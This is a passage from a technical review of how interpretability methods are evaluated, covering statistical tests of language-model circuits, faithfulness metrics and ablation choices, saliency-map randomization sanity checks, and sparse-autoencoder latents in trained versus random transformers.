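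The matched comparison shows that SAE errors are not unusually damaging for their size, but they could still follow a pattern, and the missing information could still be important. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same texts as smaller ones.

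The matched errors may also differ from real activations in ways that affect the result. Small changes to a real activation in GPT-2 have little effect on the output until they reach a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents, with some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These artificial activations behaved more like real ones than simpler mixtures did, but lacked this tolerance for small changes. Matching the average and the pattern of variation therefore removes one source of unfairness, but it doesn't make artificial activations equivalent to real ones.

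## Language-model circuits judged by both kinds of test

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests the same six circuits against both strict standards and random alternatives, so the results can be compared directly. A circuit here is a set of connections, called edges, between a language model's attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP layers, which process each word separately. The evaluator runs a circuit alone by replacing the values carried by all other edges with uninformative ones, and removes it by replacing the values carried by its own edges.

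Two of the circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit. One reverses a sequence and the other computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models:

- The induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, such as the rest of a repeated surname.
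- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect-object circuit completes "After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to" with "Ann".
- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

The last two are in GPT-2 small, and the others are in much smaller transformers.

### The strict tests

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. If it does, each should outscore the other on about half of the inputs. The null hypothesis is

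$$H_0:\ \left|P(s_C > s_M)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1 ,$$

where $s_C$ and $s_M$ are the scores of the circuit and the model on a random input. A circuit fails if the data rule out a win rate between 40 and 60 per cent. The size of the differences does not matter. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the rest passes.

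For the independence test, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's scores. If the circuit alone performs the task, the two sets of scores should be unrelated. They shuffle the model's scores among the inputs to estimate how strong a relationship would arise by chance.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues remove an edge and measure how much the circuit's score changes. They then add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change again. An edge counts as necessary if removing it changes the score more than removing a random one does in over 90 per cent of cases. A circuit fails if even one edge is unnecessary after a correction for the number of edges tested. Although this is one of the strict tests, it also relies on a comparison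 with random edges.

The last two columns of the table show the results of a test against random circuits, described below.

| Circuit | Outscores the model on | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Removal, against circuits from the rest of the model | Removal, against circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | identical scores | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
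| Induction | 3% of inputs | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The table above treats a tick in the original table of strict results as a pass, as the paper's text does. The original caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would turn the passes into failures. The docstring circuit's one pass, on minimality, is doubtful. The main text reports it, but an appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as passing, and says that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges had a significantly larger effect than random ones.

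### Tests against random circuits

Earlier researchers had reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for the indirect-object circuit. Shi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how significant this number is without a reference point. Their flexible tests provide one by comparing each circuit with 100 random circuits. They build each random circuit by following random paths through the model until it has enough edges.

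The sufficiency test compares how closely each circuit, running alone, reproduces the model's scores. To pass, a circuit must show that it beats more than 90 per cent of all random circuits of the chosen size, not just of the 100 in the sample. If its true win rate were exactly 90 per cent, the probability of at least $w$ wins would be

$$p=\sum_{k=w}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{100-k} .$$

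A circuit needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 5 per cent level, since $p$ is 0.058 with 95 wins and 0.024 with 96. This is demanding, because a circuit that really beats 95 per cent of random circuits would reach 96 wins only about 44 per cent of the time.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which failed every strict test, are significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large will usually lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each of the model's edges with probability 0.9, it will keep all 50 only about one time in 200.

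Shi and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a random circuit contains the whole candidate circuit. If the candidate is the only part of the model that can do the task, random circuits should match its faithfulness only when they contain it. The induction and docstring circuits both outperform random circuits 30 per cent the size of the model, but the induction circuit fits this prediction better.

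The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits pass when the random circuits are drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit fails when they are drawn from the whole model. Shi and colleagues suggest that a random circuit may then include some of the candidate's own edges, and that removing any of those may be enough to spoil the model's performance on the task.

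They also found that removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### What passing requires

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes unless the data reject that hypothesis. A bad circuit can therefore pass because there is too little data. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24 per cent of inputs. A circuit with that rate would pass the equivalence test about 73 per cent of the time if the evaluator tried only ten inputs.

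The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its dataset has only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. A safer design would assume that the circuit is not equivalent unless the data show that it is.

In the tests against random circuits, the null hypothesis is that the circuit does not stand out from random ones, so here too little data makes a circuit less likely to pass. With 28 or fewer random circuits, even a circuit that beat them all could not pass.

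But a circuit can pass and still include edges it barely needs. Shi and colleagues could remove about 50 per cent of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. They could also remove a few of the docstring circuit's edges. Removing a random edge from the docstring model changes almost nothing, so an edge can look necessary by comparison and still contribute very little.

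The results of the two kinds of test are compatible. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits because they contain much of what the model uses for the task, but they fail the strict tests because they leave some of it out and include unnecessary edges.

### Scaled faithfulness

Many circuit researchers report a scaled score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as

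$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does, and 0 means that it recovers nothing. These are not the best and worst possible values. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out parts of the model that work against the right answer, and below 0 by favouring the wrong one.

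Some researchers add a pass mark. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two ends of the scale. The indirect-object circuit originally scored 87 per cent on a similar scale, so it would pass despite failing all three strict tests.

That 87 per cent depends heavily on how the evaluator disables, or ablates, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with other ablation methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original researchers had replaced the outputs of whole components with averages. Replacing individual edges instead raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt rather than averages lowered it, as did ablating at every word position, not just those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations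 produced scores above 100 per cent and others below 0.

Even the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined the Tracr model that computes the share of "x" characters. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys them, so the circuit must include the edge. The circuit can leave the edge out if its value is instead replaced with the value from another input, because the two are identical. When the researchers used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three search algorithms that had previously made mistakes recovered the circuit perfectly.

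Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. They recommend replacing activations with zeros to include the mechanism by which a model decides to output a name at all, and with averages to study only how it chooses between names. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that using zeros or values from other inputs leads to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

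Scores also vary widely between prompts, and some reach tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces these extreme values to division by a number close to zero. Suppose the whole model's effect is 0.01 on one prompt and 0.90 on another, and the circuit's effects are 0.21 and 0.60. Dividing the circuit's effect by the model's gives scores of 2,100 and 67 per cent, although the circuit is closer to the model on the first prompt. Averaging the two scores gives about 1,080 per cent, while dividing the average effects gives 89 per cent. The original 87 per cent was calculated by dividing average effects, which is much less sensitive to such prompts.

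Random circuits may not get a scaled score of 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a circuit that scores 0.2 on those questions may be no better than random.

### Benchmarks for finding circuits

Mueller and colleagues compare methods by testing circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. Their circuit-model distance is the area between the faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1:

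$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk ,$$

where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges. Lower is better. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The upper figure is what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the model, since the next size tested is the whole model. On the indirect-object task, the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03.

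The random score helps identify bad methods. A method that traces information flow without intervening on the model did worse than random in three of the 11 combinations of model and task. But the random score doesn't help distinguish between good methods, which all score far from 0.75. The measure also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. A method would still score about 0.015 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges but were perfect with 2 per cent or more.

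Mueller and colleagues could check edges directly in a model trained to contain a known circuit. They measured the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random ranking scored 0.44, but measuring the exact effect of replacing each edge scored only 0.28. They suggest this last method may have scored low because it used fewer examples, or because it tested edges one at a time when several act together.

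*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. The gains were uneven. The method that discarded such edges scored 0.01 or 0.02 on several tasks, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, where an older method had scored 0.09.

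### Stability and harder comparisons

Shi and colleagues tested existing circuits, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a search would find the same circuit again. They resampled the data 100 times, repeated the search each time and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Changing the search settings sometimes reduced the overlap with a typical circuit below 0.1. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which is another fixed standard based on judgement.

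Low overlap between circuits does not prove that they work differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency groups were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms.

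The circuits' accuracy also depended on which edges Makou and colleagues kept when running them. Many evaluators keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping only the selected edges lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that differently worded prompts for the same task can produce circuits that share almost no edges. They infer that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, and doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers a whole task. The results of Makou and colleagues suggest caution about inferring different circuits from different wordings, since circuits with different edges may still do the same computation. Choosing the smallest circuit does not always settle which one is correct. In the two-unit network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two rival explanations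 each consist of a single unit.

A harder comparison set can also reverse a favourable result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than removing random components of the same number and type. With one search method, however, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits did on average. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of components that the model needs for almost everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

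Random circuits are also an easy comparison because the candidate was selected by a search and they were not. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) corrects for this by repeating the entire search on data with labels randomly swapped within pairs, much as the tests on random models repeat the whole method. A component set that passes has done better than the search would by chance, but it may not be minimal or unique.

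Other researchers offer guarantees instead of scores. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves mathematically that a circuit keeps working over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values, but the exact verifiers it needs restrict it to small models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the dataset and guarantees that the result is stable under limited changes to the data. Its language-model circuits were up to 80 per cent smaller than those found by the standard methods and at least as accurate. The guarantee covers which edges the search selects, so a search that made the same mistake on every version of the data could still be certified.

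## Randomization checks on saliency methods and the dispute over them

Random models can also expose a faulty explanation method. If an attribution map looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one, it cannot show what the trained network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to develop two checks for saliency methods, which are attribution methods that produce heat maps over images. Researchers have since used the checks to accept and reject methods, and have argued about whether the checks should be used this way.

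### The two checks

In the model-parameter randomization test, the evaluator replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the saliency map for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues usually did this as a cascade, starting with the output layer and randomizing one more layer or block at each step until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact.

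The data randomization test used a new network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images because it has learned nothing about how images relate to their real labels. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a properly trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two saliency maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman's rank correlation with the signs of the attributions and with their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth, the HOG measure, compares the directions of their edges. When they compared real maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. They did not say how far above zero a method could score and still pass.

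Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop and a variant called Guided GradCAM failed. On an X-ray of a child's bones, Guided Backprop produced nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with completely random weights. The maps from the two failed methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a network.

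A saliency map that stays the same when the network is fully randomized cannot help anyone debug that network, however convincing it looks. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, since a method that returned fresh random noise every time would also pass. Sarpong and Commey make the more general point that a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative. Plain gradients may be an example, because they did no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

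### Why some methods ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) found a mathematical reason for many of the failures. Some saliency methods pass relevance backwards from the output to the pixels, multiplying by one matrix per layer. In several of them, including a common version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), these matrices contain no negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, multiplying by a long series of such matrices makes every starting vector point in almost the same direction.

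A small example shows the effect. Suppose that every layer uses the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

One multiplication turns the starting vector for the first class, $(1,0)$, into $(0.6,0.4)$, and the one for the second class, $(0,1)$, into $(0.4,0.6)$. After five multiplications, the two vectors are $(0.5002,0.4998)$ and $(0.4998,0.5002)$, so the map is almost the same whichever class it is supposed to explain. Randomising the last layers changes only the vector that enters the earlier ones, so it hardly affects the map either.

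Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen one. The affected methods had an SSIM very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so any cut-off between those two ranges would separate the groups. Randomising the weights divided the methods into the same two groups.

They also confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept Guided Backprop's maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. Guided Backprop therefore depends on some of the weights, but it still ignores the last layer, where the network chooses between classes.

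### Integrated Gradients and its minus signs

Whether Integrated Gradients passed the randomization check depended on the measure. When Adebayo and colleagues used the absolute values of the attributions, the rank correlation between the original and randomized models' maps stayed high, as did SSIM and HOG similarity. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

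The dispute began before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared, when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*, arguing that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

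One choice was to ignore the sign of each attribution, which shows whether a pixel raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the class score. In one example, randomising the weights turned the attributions for parts of a handwritten "8" from positive to negative, a change that absolute values hide.

The other choice was to include pixels whose attributions could never change. Integrated Gradients multiplies each attribution by the difference between the pixel and the reference input. With a black reference input, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, whatever the network's weights are, and nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. Two maps that share zeros in 80 per cent of their pixels and are otherwise unrelated still have a rank correlation of about 0.98 between their absolute values.

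Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlation using only the nonzero pixels, and it fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because both maps were still multiplied by the same pixel values. When they multiplied one image by two sets of random numbers, the absolute values of the results had an average correlation of 0.424. Maps with no learned information in common therefore still score about 0.4 on this measure.

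Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that Integrated Gradients does not ignore the weights, but not that people can read its maps safely. In the later paper, Adebayo and colleagues included the signed correlation and shifted the emphasis to visual inspection. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, so a viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the visualisations need more work.

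Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On images, removing the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM after randomization, but the signed rank correlation was close to zero either way. On a language model that classifies film reviews, both versions passed, because the method sums many positive and negative numbers for each word, which largely cancels out the input's influence. A method that fails on photographs may therefore still be sensitive to the weights of a text model.

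### When the right answer looks like the random one

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the checks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map should highlight it, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The maps for the trained and random networks could then look alike even though the method works. Many ImageNet photographs show a single object in the centre and have the same problem.

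They designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The random network's saliency map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both showed this difference, so both passed the randomization check.

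Yona and Greenfeld compared only example maps, and did so by eye, but this is enough to show that Guided Backprop can respond to training. The result does not contradict Sixt and colleagues, because training on the new task can change the early layers, which influence Guided Backprop, and the method may still ignore the last layer. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that even a carefully designed check may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

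### What randomising from the top leaves behind

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomization and deletion tests favour different saliency methods. They ran both tests on three image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the deletion test, they replaced the 30 most important patches of each photograph with blurred versions. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on deletion, but did worse than them on randomization.

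Deletion depends on the reference input, as Picard and colleagues showed, so this disagreement does not reveal which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues therefore looked for faults in the randomization test itself, and found one in the similarity measure. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of a patch in the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor almost vanishes. Noise therefore gets close to the best possible score. The gradients of many networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient methods do so well.

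The other fault is in the cascade. If only the top half of the network is random and the lower half does not respond to a patch of grass, the top half cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization, so the two maps should stay somewhat similar. When Binder and colleagues randomized a classifier above its twelfth layer, the outlines of faces and fish stayed prominent in the LRP maps, while grass and water stayed faint.

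Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups of activations, equal in number, feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group is ten times as strong as the other. According to a theorem in the paper, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. The parts of an image that excite the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output, even though the output has changed.

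Randomising a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. Residual networks, for example, have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly related to the original scores. A faithful saliency map should also have stayed much the same, but a test that rewards change would have given it a lower score.

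These arguments are strongest for the early steps of the cascade, since no learned layers remain by the last step. They do not justify a method that gives the same map for every class. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should react to the weights, but say that similarity scores should be used only to test whether randomization has any effect. Among methods that pass, lower similarity may mean only that the maps are noisier.

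### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before measuring similarity. It also randomises the network from the bottom layer up, so that learned lower layers cannot pass on their information.

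Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backprop, as one would expect if noise had been making the gradient methods look better. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so most of the difference remained.

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

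$$\mathrm{eMPRT}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat e$ is the map for the random one. The complexity $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. If complexity rises from 2.0 for the trained network to 2.5 for the random one, the score is 0.25. Pure noise is about equally complex for both networks, so it should score near zero and no longer has an advantage.

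But a histogram does not record where each value appears in the map. If the highlighted region moved from the bird to the sky and the mix of values stayed the same, the score would still be zero even though the map had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues tested the reliability of the original test and two new versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, under slight and severe disturbances. They used the same kind of 0-to-1 score that Eiras-Franco and colleagues used for their Quality Gap Estimate. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and attribution methods, the average score was 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.65 for Efficient MPRT. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 combinations, but often by less than the variation between repeated runs.

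The choice of version matters more for the ranking of methods. Guided Backprop, which Adebayo and colleagues had rejected, ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad under Efficient MPRT. Random maps generally ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked below them.

Every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues say that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. They also say that all of them perform poorly in absolute terms, partly because no map became as complex as the theoretical maximum. That standard is very strict because even a faithful map of a random network need not look like pure noise, since the image and the architecture still shape the network's output.

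The new scores are also easy to misread. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, applied all three versions to GradCAM on 90 saved stages of training and got scores at or near zero throughout. They treat low scores as good on every version, although a higher Efficient MPRT is better by the original definition. Zero is an excellent result on the other two versions, where it means the maps have nothing in common, but on Efficient MPRT it means complexity did not change. Göller and colleagues conclude that the metrics do not suit GradCAM.

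### How much change is enough

Even a yes-or-no test needs a cut-off. According to *Explanation Quality Metrics*, part of the documentation for the image-classification toolkit autotimm, a method passes if the correlation between its maps for the original and randomised networks is below 0.5. A second check, called "data randomization", uses the same cut-off but compares the maps for two classes on the same network, without any training on shuffled labels.

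The results below show how much such a cut-off depends on the measure. The second set of maps comes from *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation.

| Maps | Similarity measure | After randomization | Below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, digits | Rank correlation, absolute values | nearly 1 | no |
| Integrated Gradients, digits | The same, nonzero pixels only | about 0.4 | yes |
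| Integrated Gradients, digits | Rank correlation with signs | 0.0 | yes |
| Built-in map | Cosine similarity | 0.963 | no |
| Built-in map | Rank correlation of patches | negative | yes |
| Built-in map | Overlap of the top 10 per cent | 0.109 | yes |

The overlap of 0.109 is close to the 0.10 expected by chance, so the built-in map had lost almost all of its original ranking. Cosine similarity did not reveal this because the map is smooth and has no negative values. For example, the maps $(1.0, 1.1, 0.9)$ and $(1.1, 0.9, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of −0.5.

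Researchers have not settled on a measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values, a measure that Sundararajan and Taly criticised. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, only SSIM showed a change when the researchers randomised the last three layers of a classifier. Its values ranged from about 0.45 to 0.56, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have split closely related methods.

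One alternative is to report how much a saliency map changes without setting a pass mark. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation. This measure counts a map whose signs have all flipped as unchanged. Reporting the amount of change also encourages readers to rank methods by it, which Binder and colleagues warn against.

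A better-founded cut-off would start from the similarity expected between two maps that share no learned information, such as Sundararajan and Taly's 0.424. An evaluator could estimate this by comparing maps from many pairs of random networks, much as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses random models to calculate a p-value. However, an edge detector would produce identical maps for both networks in every pair, so its expected similarity would be 1. It would therefore pass a test that checked only whether maps from trained and random networks were more alike than maps from two random networks.

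The evaluator therefore also needs to know how much of the map comes from the image alone. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) addresses this for a weather model by comparing the trained model's map, the random model's map and the input with one another. If all three are alike, the method is mostly copying the input. These comparisons do not determine how much copying is acceptable. A meteorologist who wants to know which parts of the input the model used may tolerate more copying than an engineer who wants to know what training changed.

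## Feature explanations that random components also earn

Researchers have run similar checks on feature explanations, testing whether SAE latents get equally high automated interpretability scores when the language model, or part of the SAE, is random. If they do, a high score doesn't show that the SAE has found something the language model learned.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

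- The trained model.
- The model as it was before training.
- A model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place.
- A control that keeps the trained weights but replaces a word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appears.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents. A judge read texts with certain words marked and used the description to decide whether those were the words that activate the latent. The score is the judge's AUC, where chance is 0.5.

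In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds only on the smallest model. With 100 latents per SAE, they could have missed modest differences in the larger models.

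Earlier researchers, however, found that automated interpretability scores did separate a trained single-layer transformer from a random one. Others found that SAEs extract far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The overlap found in larger language models therefore does not hold for every network.

The score also failed to separate good SAEs from poor ones. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on the billion-parameter Pythia model, with only four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones but received similar automated interpretability scores.

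### What the random latents respond to

The latents from random models mostly respond to single words. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activated on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in text about trainers at a tennis club, task trainers for medical students and Asics trainers.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over words,

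$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on word $t$ in its top examples. A latent that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

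High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. Its latents activated on many unrelated words, and the descriptions failed to capture a pattern. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they activated on many different words and a description still captured the pattern. The average score across latents hides this group, because a latent for one word can score as well as a latent for an abstract idea.

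A latent that responds only to "trainers" is easy to describe correctly, so a metric of description accuracy should score it highly. But that score is not evidence of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that the average score does not show this.

They suggest two reasons why random networks produce such clear latents. One is that the input already has the structure SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose an activation is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features, most of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

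$$Wx=(WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find those features. Text is sparse in this sense before any network processes it, because most words are rare.

The other possible reason is that random networks create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, SAEs compressed the output almost as well as they did when the inputs were sparse. Heap and colleagues do not decide between the two reasons. The noise control suggests that created structure would not be enough for high scores, since descriptions worked only when each word had a consistent embedding. But that control used trained weights, so it does not directly test the structure that random networks create.

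### Recovering planted features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model trained and tests the SAE. Its first experiment uses artificial activations built from known features, which are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation is a weighted sum of about 20 of these features. The SAEs have 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so a perfect SAE could have one latent for every feature.

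A feature $f_i$ counts as recovered if some latent's direction $d_j$ is close enough to it:

$$\max_j \cos(f_i,d_j) > 0.8 .$$

The cut-off is a convention, but it is far above chance. The best match among 3,200 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

When all the features were equally common, two popular SAE designs explained 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, the designs explained 71 per cent of the variance and recovered 225 and 297 features (7 and 9 per cent), almost all of them among the most common. Explaining most of the variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

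In a later version of the paper, three of four designs did about as badly. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered far more. The researchers dismiss this as an artefact of the artificial data, because TopK had no clear advantage over partly random SAEs on a real language model. But they also argue that the metrics used on the real model cannot show whether an SAE has found true features. If so, those metrics cannot show that TopK's advantage disappears on a real model.

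The features in the artificial data may also be unusually hard to recover. Heap and colleagues ran a similar test with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. With enough latents and the right penalty on active latents, their SAEs recovered nearly all the features. The harder test had 32 features per dimension instead of two, and about ten times as many active features per dimension. Nobody knows how densely features are packed in a real language model, so we can't assume the 9 per cent figure applies to one.

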